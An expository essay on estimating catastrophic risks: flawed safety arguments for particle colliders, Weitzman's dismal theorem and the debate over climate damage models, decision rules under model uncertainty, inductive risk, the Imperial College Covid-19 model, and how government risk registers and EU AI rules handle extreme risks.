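The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a hard science, understood the relevant theory and knew that the stakes were high. But Ord and colleagues chose the case because it went wrong, so it doesn't show how often such models fail.

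Ord and colleagues use error rates from several fields to estimate how often risk calculations are wrong. Journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. In hospitals, 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose, even though lives depend on getting it right. Ord and colleagues think risk assessors are probably more careful, but not thousands of times more careful, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation.

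This is a sensible guess, but it doesn't measure how often safety arguments fail. Most of the errors in the journals were slips in rounding or copying, many of which don't affect a paper's conclusion. But plenty of serious errors never lead to a retraction.

### Particle colliders

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, which began running in 2000, might produce a "strangelet". This is a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, many at much higher energies, without destroying it.

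This argument has a gap, because a strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would be moving very fast and might pass through without reacting, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on could be slow. A 1999 analysis therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, and new stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would destroy stars, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how many there can be. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

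Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, which they say would "easily overshadow" the risk estimate. But the argument could contain a mistake without a disaster happening. Mistakes would contribute more to the risk than the estimate itself only if the chance of disaster given a mistake were above about 1 in 1.5 million. That may well be so, but it needs a separate argument.

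In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found what they considered a flaw in the reasoning, since nobody could observe that the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as proof that an important safety argument can contain an unnoticed flaw. In this case the flaw turned out not to mean danger, and it may not have been a flaw if Thomas is right that survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way.

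For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main fear was that it would create tiny black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each designed to work if the previous ones failed:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made equally dangerous ones on Earth long ago.
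3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will last anyway, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Relying on several arguments is safer than relying on one, but how much safer depends on whether they could fail for the same reason. If each of the three arguments has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all of them, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 1,000. The second and third arguments both rely on cosmic rays, so they aren't fully independent.

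Giddings and Mangano's paper concludes that there is no significant risk but doesn't give a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at a conference in Oxford. At that level, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assessment is flawed.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the LHC would have to be for it to be acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument times the chance that the argument is flawed, $P(X \mid \neg A)P(\neg A)$, has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They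 saw no good argument for a figure that low and wanted further analysis before the collider started. It has since run for years without causing a disaster, but this is hardly any evidence about a risk of one in a million.

They recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations independently, and that one team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another assesses it objectively. If the theory also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, researchers can check whether these accidents occur at the predicted rate. This check may not help with colliders, because a strangelet that consumes planets has no obvious smaller version.

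### Objections to the method

The chance of disaster given a flaw is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the report's estimate at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

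Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of this probability for the LHC, but they think it would be too bold to set it below 0.15% without a substantive argument. This puts the burden of proof on the physicists. That may be reasonable when the stakes are so high, but it doesn't make the probability any larger. Finding a flaw in a safety report's argument removes one reason for thinking an experiment is safe, but someone who had other good reasons before reading the report could still have them.

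Using two meanings of "flawed" in the same calculation is also an easy mistake. If the word covers every error, flaws are common but most are harmless, so the chance of disaster given a flaw is very small. If it covers only errors that would overturn the conclusion, flaws are rarer, but the chance of disaster given one is larger. Multiplying the frequency of all errors by the chance of disaster given a serious one would overstate the risk.

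The guess is easier to defend if a rival estimate exists. In the dispute over influenza research, Fouchier estimated less than one accident in 33 billion years, while Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a risk of 0.01% to 0.1% a year. If there is just a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed and the higher estimate applies instead, the yearly risk is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, at least 3,000 times his figure. For black holes, there is no such record of accidents on which to base a rival estimate.

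One objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but is harder to apply to new technologies, because critics can usually describe some way for one to cause a disaster, and the method sets no threshold for how plausible it must be before the risks stop cancelling. Not using a technology can also be dangerous, and the arguments for that danger may be flawed too.

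The argument also applies to itself. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The overall chance is then

$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7}$$

This is still about a hundred times the report's figure. They conclude that even serious doubts about their method shouldn't reduce its estimates by more than a factor of ten. But the reduction depends on how serious the doubts are, since someone 99.9% sure the method was wrong would get only 2 in a billion.

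Their reply works because the highest estimate tends to dominate an average, and the same arithmetic would support a much worse argument. If a crank puts the risk at 1 in 100 and we give him a 1% chance of being right, his claim alone contributes 1 in 10,000 to the average, a hundred times Ord and colleagues' own estimate. To keep his claim from dominating, we would have to be more than 99.99% sure he was wrong, and few people have practice distinguishing that level of confidence from 99%.

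## Choosing when the model cannot be tested

Governments have to choose precautions even when nobody can settle probabilities like these. The standard rule is to pick the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a well-tested model deserves 99.9% of the weight and predicts a loss of 1, while an untested model has the other 0.1% and predicts a loss of 100,000. The expected loss is

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100{,}000 \approx 101$$

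About 99% of this total loss comes from the untested model, so halving that model's share would nearly halve the total. Further work on the tested model would hardly change it.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that in the case of climate change there may be no limit to this effect. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares the present with a time about two centuries ahead. Consumption per person is 1 now and $C$ then, after subtracting climate damage. Economists often assume that the benefit people get from consumption, called utility, is

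$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ measures how much people dislike risk. Weitzman suggests a value of 2, which makes utility $-1/C$ and the value of a little extra consumption $1/C^2$. Both the loss and the value of extra consumption then grow without limit as $C$ approaches zero.

Let $Y = \ln C$ be the growth of consumption. The amount society should give up now for one certain extra unit in the future is proportional to the average of $e^{-\eta Y}$. If $Y$ has a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this average is finite:

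$$E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right] = e^{-\eta\mu + \eta^2 s^2/2}$$

But nobody knows $s$. Analysts have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, $n$, and the true value might be much larger. Averaging over the possible values of $s$ turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail: far from the centre, its density shrinks only in proportion to $|Y|^{-(n+k)}$, where $k$ represents analysts' prior knowledge. The value of extra consumption grows exponentially, so it eventually grows faster than the density shrinks, whatever $n$ and $k$ are. The table shows this for $\eta = 2$ and $n + k = 10$, leaving out constants.

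| Consumption left, as a share of today's | Value of an extra unit | Value × normal density | Value × fat-tailed density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 148 | 22,000 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 485 million | $10^{-13}$ | 0.05 |
| 1 in 485 million | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | $10^{-70}$ | 23,000 |

The numbers in the last column keep growing, so their total is infinite, and so is the expected loss. With more data, the growth would start further out, but no finite amount of data would stop it.

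Nobody could live on a 485-millionth of today's consumption, so Weitzman adds a minimum level below which society dies. He ties this minimum to a quantity $\lambda$, which measures how much extra consumption society would want in exchange for a small risk of its own destruction. For individuals, he takes $\lambda$ to be about 100, so people would want roughly 1% more consumption to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. For a whole civilisation it is presumably much higher. Strictly, the dismal theorem is that the value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption rises without limit as $\lambda$ does, however many observations analysts have.

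In one of his examples, $\lambda$ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Society should then be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. His assumptions imply that, for a probability $q$ and $\eta = 2$, the share worth paying is

$$\frac{q\lambda}{1+q\lambda}$$

This would be 33% if $\lambda$ were 100 and 98% if it were 10,000. Setting a minimum removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on a price that nobody knows how to measure.

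Weitzman doesn't claim to know what governments should do about this. He warns against abandoning cost-benefit analysis and against treating $\lambda$ as one more parameter to look up. But he puts the burden of proof on analysts who leave out extreme outcomes.

### What the theorem needs

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition is that the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined that the world could deflect a killer asteroid for \$10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should pay even if the chance of an impact is $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Real societies accept tiny risks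 of catastrophe when removing them would be extremely expensive.

For the expected loss to be infinite, the tail must also be fat enough. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a small share $c$ of its normal level is proportional to $c^k$. The expected loss is then infinite only if aversion to risk is greater than $1 + k$. To estimate $k$, Nordhaus used data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. Even at the low end of that range, aversion to risk would have to be above 3.3, whereas Weitzman's own figure is 2.

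But this evidence concerns a different tail from Weitzman's. Nordhaus gives *consumption* a power-law tail, while Weitzman gives one to its *logarithm*, which makes extremely low consumption far more likely. In Weitzman's version, the total is infinite whatever the exponent. The national disasters are also a doubtful proxy for a global one, because countries such as Liberia collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid. Nordhaus doubts that climate damage could be as large an economic shock as the Second World War or genocide, but that is much of what he and Weitzman disagree about.

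Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how hot the world might get. Weitzman averaged the upper tails of 22 studies and added an allowance for carbon escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures he called "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus objected that averaging the tails of separate studies exaggerates the uncertainty, since each study adds information. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice to argue for an upper limit of around 12°C. In the ice record, carbon dioxide caused warming, but warming also released carbon dioxide, so a simple correlation should overstate how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet.

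Later evidence has favoured Nordhaus on this point. In 2021 the IPCC judged that the warming from a doubling of CO2 was very likely between 2 and 5°C, though this range leaves out some slow feedbacks that Weitzman wanted to include. But a limit on warming does not limit the harm it could do. Weitzman replies in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the value of what might be lost is bounded only by the value of civilisation, or perhaps of life on Earth. He adds that Nordhaus's own models use the same kind of utility function, so if it can produce absurd results, those models are fragile too.

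Nordhaus's most useful point for decision-makers is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. The tail matters to a choice only to the extent that the options change it. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, for example, the expected loss from them might be infinite but would be the same whatever a government did.

### Damage functions

Economists comparing climate policies need to know how much harm each degree of warming does. Integrated assessment models, which link the economy to a simple climate model, estimate this harm with a damage function. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck answered the question in his title with "very little". He argued that modellers had essentially made up the damage functions, without theory or data to support them, and that the models provided no information about a catastrophe,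 which might matter most. He thought the models' precision gave a false impression of knowledge.

Weitzman had made a similar complaint. Almost any curve can fit the damage a modeller assumes for mild warming, but different curves give very different results for severe warming. Suppose consumption falls to $1/(1+aT^b)$ of its normal level after $T$ degrees of warming, and that the loss at 2°C is 1%.

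| Warming | Loss if $b = 2$ | Loss if $b = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1% | 1% |
| 6°C | 8% | 45% |
| 12°C | 27% | 93% |

Nordhaus's model used a squared term, which, according to Weitzman, economists chose because it was familiar and easy to interpret. He also notes that multiplying consumption by a damage factor lets economic growth make up for heat rather easily. If modelers instead subtract damage from utility separately, the optimal cuts in emissions are much larger in the same model, even without any uncertainty. In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, Stern likewise argues that the models' assumptions about growth, damage and risk come close to ruling out catastrophe in advance.

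John Weyant defended the models in a 2017 symposium with Pindyck, as did Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock in a joint paper. All three accepted that the models had serious gaps but argued for improving them. A model's assumptions are explicit, so critics can replace a damage function and see what changes, as Weitzman did. Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly about the chance and cost of a catastrophe. But experts must also have some idea of how warming causes harm, and that idea is harder to inspect than an equation.

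The defence works for claims of the form "if damage follows this curve, then this policy is best". Neither the defence nor the experts provide evidence for the curve at 6°C. Pindyck's criticism therefore applies mostly to quoting a single figure from such a model without stating its assumptions.

### Three rules for the same choice

Suppose a government has three policies and three models, and nobody can test which model is right. The government gives the models weights of 90%, 8% and 2%. The table shows the loss from each policy under each model, followed by three ways of scoring each policy.

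| Policy | Model 1 (90%) | Model 2 (8%) | Model 3 (2%) | Expected loss | Largest regret | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 100 | **3.6** | 84 | 100 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 30 | 5.74 | **14** | 30 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 16 | 15.02 | 15 | **16** |

Expected loss favours policy A:

$$\text{A: } 0.9\times0 + 0.08\times20 + 0.02\times100 = 3.6$$
$$\text{B: } 0.9\times5 + 0.08\times8 + 0.02\times30 = 5.74$$
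$$\text{C: } 0.9\times15 + 0.08\times15 + 0.02\times16 = 15.02$$

This rule assumes that the weights are meaningful and that a loss of 100 is ten times as bad as a loss of 10. If the loss from A under model 3 were above 207 instead of 100, the rule would favour B. An analyst who isn't sure whether an unprecedented disaster would be twice as bad as the model predicts can't be sure that A is the better choice.

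Minimax regret does not use the weights. A policy's regret under a model is its loss minus the lowest loss any of the policies has under that model. The lowest losses under the three models are 0, 8 and 16, so the regrets are 0, 12 and 84 for A, 5, 0 and 14 for B, and 15, 7 and 0 for C. The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is B.

This choice can depend on options that nobody wants, even though it seems a sensible compromise. If we add a policy D with losses of 60, 60 and 10, none of the three rules would pick it, but it lowers the smallest loss under model 3 from 16 to 10. The largest regret for B rises to 20, while for C it stays at 15, so minimax regret now picks C.

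Minimax loss picks the policy whose worst result is least bad, which is C in the original table. It does not use the weights, so it would still pick C if model 3 had a probability of one in a billion, even though C has a loss of 15 under the model that is almost certainly right. Whoever adds the most frightening model can therefore determine the decision. The rule makes most sense when a loss above some level would be intolerable and the loss from taking the precaution is acceptable.

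All three rules assume that the list of models is complete enough. A fourth model in which policy C itself causes a disaster could change every answer.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a different order of work in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts usually agree on probabilities first and then look for the best policy. In robust decision making, they start with a policy and look for conditions in which it fails:

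1. The people responsible for the decision list their goals, their options, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs each policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. Analysts mark the runs in which a policy misses its goals and search for a few conditions that most of those runs share.
4. They design changes that would help under those conditions, and work out what the changes would cost if the conditions never occurred.
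5. The decision-makers judge whether the conditions are likely enough to justify the cost. They can then repeat the process with the improved policy.

Probabilities enter only at the end, when people judge how likely particular conditions are. In the table, policy A has a lower expected loss than B until the weight on model 3 reaches about 4.9%, if the extra weight comes from model 1. People who put the weight at 1% and people who put it at 3% can both accept A, even though they disagree about the model. If others put it at 10%, everyone at least knows that the disagreement over this weight is the one that affects the choice.

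Lempert and David Groves applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a fast-growing part of southern California. The agency's long-term plan relied on groundwater and recycled water. The plan did worst when the region became much drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced water imports, all at the same time. A version that monitored supplies and added measures as needed did better than a fixed one, and some early investment in water efficiency made it even more reliable.

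A water agency gets years of warning from falling supplies, so it can put off expensive measures until it sees signs of trouble. Adaptive plans are less help against a nuclear war or a fast-spreading engineered virus, where the first clear sign may come too late. All the runs also share the structure of the model that generated them. Analysts who judge a policy by the share of runs in which it fails are treating the runs as equally likely, and so using probabilities that nobody chose deliberately.

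### How much evidence is enough

A scientist who says that a danger is real, or that it isn't, might be wrong. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists therefore have to make value judgements. No evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

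If a false alarm costs $F$ and a missed danger costs $M$, it is better to treat something as dangerous whenever the probability of danger is above

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The probability needed to call a danger established is 50% if missing a real danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if missing the danger is 99 times as bad. Two scientists could therefore agree completely on the evidence and still disagree about whether to call a danger established, if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

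One objection is that this lets values into findings. If scientists may demand less evidence for conclusions that would be dangerous to ignore, readers can't tell how much of a warning comes from the data and how much from the scientist's priorities. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the value judgments to the people who make the decision.

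Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the claim that 5% is the right figure, and that claim also needs enough evidence. Heather Douglas developed the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which shows that decisions about how much evidence is enough come up throughout a study. In one of her examples, from research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Somebody had to decide whether to classify the doubtful ones as cancer, which could lead to unnecessary regulation, or as harmless, which could leave people exposed to dioxin.

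Douglas also limits the role of values. Scientists may use them to decide how much evidence is enough, but must not treat them as evidence. A pathologist may classify doubtful tumours cautiously because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but must not ignore clear slides because the result would be inconvenient. The limit is sensible, though outsiders may struggle to tell whether a scientist has kept to it.

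Gregor Betz, another defender of value-free science, suggests that scientists weaken their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them, for example by giving a wide range or saying only that an outcome is possible. This often works, but it can make a report useless for making decisions. Weakening claims also doesn't remove every choice, because a catastrophe model contains hundreds of assumptions, too many to report a result for every combination. For instance, the IPCC couldn't use climate models to decide whether to lower its confidence in their projections by one category or two. Scientists can't avoid choices like this, but they can publish the result of each option and explain why they preferred one.

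### When a small probability keeps the stakes high

Some philosophers accept expected value but disagree about which small probabilities to include. In Thorstad's model, reducing existential risk is enormously valuable only if the risk will soon fall very low and stay there, which he thinks is probably false. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that this doubt isn't enough to rule out enormous stakes. If one credible model implies them, even a 1% chance that it is right makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other models imply. Chappell builds on Ord and colleagues' point that the chance that an argument is flawed can be much larger than the probability it estimates.

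He allows two exceptions. Another model might imply equally large stakes in the opposite direction and cancel out the first, or a claim might be so incredible that it deserves almost no probability. He puts a stranger's promise of astronomical rewards in exchange for your wallet in the second category, but thinks a lasting fall in existential risk is far more believable.

Thorstad objects that Chappell assigns a substantial probability without giving substantial evidence for it. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. Thorstad imagines a future in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would give it a probability below $10^{-100}$. Most detailed claims about the distant future must be very unlikely, since they contradict one another. The falling-risk hypothesis also combines several claims: risk is high now, will fall within a few centuries, will fall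 by several orders of magnitude, and will stay low for perhaps a million years or more.

In the earlier example, falling risk needed a probability of only about 1 in 2,000 to matter as much as constant risk. If we grant that risk is high now and give each of the other three claims a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all of them hold is 1 in 1,000, and Chappell's conclusion stands. At 5% each, it is 1 in 8,000, and constant risk contributes more. We have no record of similar cases to show whether 5% or 10% is more accurate. The claims also support one another, because a civilisation that had learned to cut its risk a thousandfold might well know how to keep it low.

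Chappell answers that he was explaining how expected value works, not offering evidence for a particular probability. He also denies that the burden of proof falls only on people who find a hypothesis plausible. He seems right that "probably false" leaves the conclusion open, and Thorstad seems right that somebody then has to argue for the probability, but neither point establishes what the probability is.

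In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney finds that the case for prioritising the far future looks robust if we simply maximise expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, that case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. People who refuse such bets can therefore reject the conclusion without disputing any number in the calculation.

A comment on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* shows how easily those payoffs can take over. A reader objected that a very long future requires absurd confidence that risk will become practically zero, then withdrew the objection after noticing that risk could fall quite slowly. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 2 in the second century from now, 1 in 3 in the third, and $1/N$ in the $N$th. The chance of surviving $N$ centuries is then $1/N$, and the expected length of the future is

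$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots = \infty$$

The first million centuries contribute only about 14 to this total. The rest comes from the chance of lasting longer than that. It disappears if risk stops falling once it reaches one in a million per century, and nobody could detect that the fall had stopped within the lifetime of any government.

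## How governments have used and checked these models

Governments usually have to act before anyone can settle arguments like these. In March 2020, British ministers had days to decide how to respond to Covid-19. The models they drew on included a simulation that researchers at Imperial College London had adapted from earlier work on influenza.

### Imperial College's Report 9

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) asked how far Britain and the United States could limit COVID-19 deaths and demand for hospital beds before a vaccine existed. They compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic but let immunity build up as people caught the disease. Suppression would bring the average number of people each case infects below 1 and keep it there until a vaccine arrived, which might take eighteen months or more.

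The model follows simulated individuals who meet others at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. At the start, each case infects 2.4 other people on average, an estimate from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. Of every 1,000 infected people in Britain, about 44 go to hospital, 13 need critical care and 9 die. The modellers also had to assume how well people would cooperate, for example that 70% of households would isolate a sick member and 50% would quarantine everybody in the home.

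The table gives their projections for Great Britain, which could provide at most about 5,000 critical care beds. The ranges depend on how bad things get before the government acts.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance the over-70s | about 250,000 | about 60,000 |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
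| The same suppression measures, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

The first row assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. In that case the virus would infect 81% of the population. Multiplying Britain's 65 million people by 81% and then by a fatality rate of 0.9% gives about 470,000 deaths, so little of the simulation's detail was needed to produce the report's most famous number. The fatality rate mattered much more. Its 95% range, 0.4% to 1.4%, would by itself put the total between about 230,000 and 790,000.

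The detail matters more for comparing policies. In the mitigation runs, three months of isolation and household quarantine reduced deaths by 31%. When distancing for the whole population was added, the reduction was only 13% to 19%, because more people were still susceptible when the measures ended. Suppression had the same weakness, since infections would rebound if distancing stopped. With all the measures in the last row, Britain would have to keep distancing in force for more than 70% of two years.

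Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had ruled out mitigation only in the previous few days. Earlier planning had assumed half as much demand for critical care, and the National Health Service had since become more certain of how many beds it could add. The team estimated that demand under the best mitigation policy would be at least eight times capacity. Half that demand would still have been about four times capacity, so the better information about beds was probably important too. The team concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

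The British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact on the day Report 9 came out, and ordered them to stay at home a week later. It also republished the report as *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, describing it as the best assessment of the evidence at the time. The White House issued its first national distancing guidelines on the same day as the report. Two weeks later, its coronavirus coordinator, Deborah Birx, showed a chart projecting 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths if nobody intervened. Report 9 had projected 2.2 million. It's hard to say how much difference the report made, since other groups had models too and both governments could see what was happening in Italian hospitals.

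### Rerunning the model

After critics complained that they couldn't inspect the code, Imperial released a cleaned-up version. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to regenerate the main tables. These files have a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent researcher reruns the code behind a publication. Rerunning the code verifies the tables but doesn't test the program's assumptions.

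Winsberg and Harvard discuss a more searching test, which Wouter Edeling and colleagues published in 2021. The code has 940 input parameters. Edeling's team considered 60 of them, narrowed these to the 19 that seemed to matter most, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios with different values of those inputs. To compare the uncertainty going in with the uncertainty coming out, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In one scenario it averaged 0.195 for the inputs and 0.61 for the predicted deaths:

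$$\frac{0.61}{0.195} \approx 3.1$$

The model therefore roughly tripled the relative uncertainty in its inputs, and doubled it in the other scenario, which had looser controls. Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: how long people are infected before they become infectious, how well distancing works, and how soon sick people isolate.

Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths under the stricter scenario. The average in the new runs was nearly twice that, and a few unlikely combinations of inputs gave five or six times the Report 9 figure. Even six times 8,700 is only about 52,000, roughly a tenth of the deaths projected without any measures. The runs therefore don't support the conclusions Winsberg and Harvard draw from them, that "most values" of the inputs would give five or six times as many deaths and that a proper sensitivity analysis would have shown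 little benefit from suppression.

Before governments used the model, Ferguson and colleagues had tried several infection rates and fatality rates and found that the ranking of policies hardly changed. This contradicts Winsberg and Harvard's further claim that nobody had studied the model's sensitivity to its parameters by then. But Ferguson and colleagues published no comparable test of how well distancing works, which turned out to be one of the most influential inputs. A minister who saw only the figure of 8,700 could not have known how easily the model could produce 17,000.

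### Was the projection wrong?

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would respond to the epidemic, although critics often cite it as a failed prediction. The suppression projections are closer to what Britain attempted, and they were too low. The highest was 120,000 deaths over two years, while the United Kingdom recorded more than 150,000. This comparison is also imperfect, because the government relaxed and reimposed its measures on a different schedule from the one in the model, new variants spread faster, and vaccines arrived sooner than many had expected.

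Edeling's team found that neither scenario they ran matched the British death count well. Infections in the model rose too slowly at first, probably because the real epidemic had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. This error is important for a government deciding whether it can wait another week, but it doesn't show that the model ranked the policies wrongly.

Sweden comes closer to a test of the projection without measures, because it kept many schools, restaurants and bars open. Winsberg and Harvard point out that its death toll wasn't unusual for Europe. This counts against the idea that only strict orders could have prevented a disaster on the projected scale. But Swedes reduced their contacts voluntarily, so we can't learn from Sweden what would have happened if nobody had changed their behaviour. No other country can provide that evidence either, so this part of the model will probably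 never be tested directly.

### Official lists of extreme risks

Governments also assess disasters that haven't started. The UK's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning a severe but plausible version of it. Officials score the scenario's likelihood over the next five years, or two years for attacks, and its impact. The table shows the scales for likelihood and two kinds of impact.

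| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The scale works well for floods and train crashes but groups together extreme disasters that differ greatly in size or likelihood. The pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths, gets the same score for deaths as an accident that kills 1,001 people. The lowest likelihood band includes both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. An official who ranked risks by their scores would have no reason to spend more on preventing the end of civilisation than on preventing a large industrial accident of equal likelihood.

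Planning around one scenario per risk has also failed in practice. The 2017 register had a very severe scenario for pandemic influenza, but its scenario for other new infectious diseases involved at most about 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, but its death toll was closer to the influenza scenario's. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the country's focus on influenza and recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios.

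The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Department of Homeland Security to assess such risks over the next thirty years. RAND researchers led by Henry Willis produced the assessment in 2024. It covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. The researchers could give frequencies for asteroid impacts and very large eruptions, which leave craters and ash that geologists can date, but they gave none for an AI catastrophe, which has no historical record and whose likelihood depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

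This is a defensible way to treat the evidence, but readers who take a missing number to mean a small risk will get the priorities backwards. The hazards with the firmest numbers are natural ones, and humanity's long survival shows that the natural risk of extinction is low. Most specialists worry more about hazards that have weak numbers or none. Giving AI a precise probability wouldn't help, because it would look as reliable as the asteroid figure with far less evidence behind it. A published range, with the reasons for both ends, would at least let readers compare the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids.

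Some gaps in the British register have other causes. Officials publish less about attacks because the details could help attackers. They also class the wider effects of AI as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over time, so the register's matrix, which covers only sudden events, leaves them out. The matrix includes sudden disasters caused by AI only in particular forms, such as cyberattacks.

### What AI rules ask for

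The European Union has gone furthest in asking AI companies for risk estimates. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies that follow the code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they develop scenarios, model how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they would accept.

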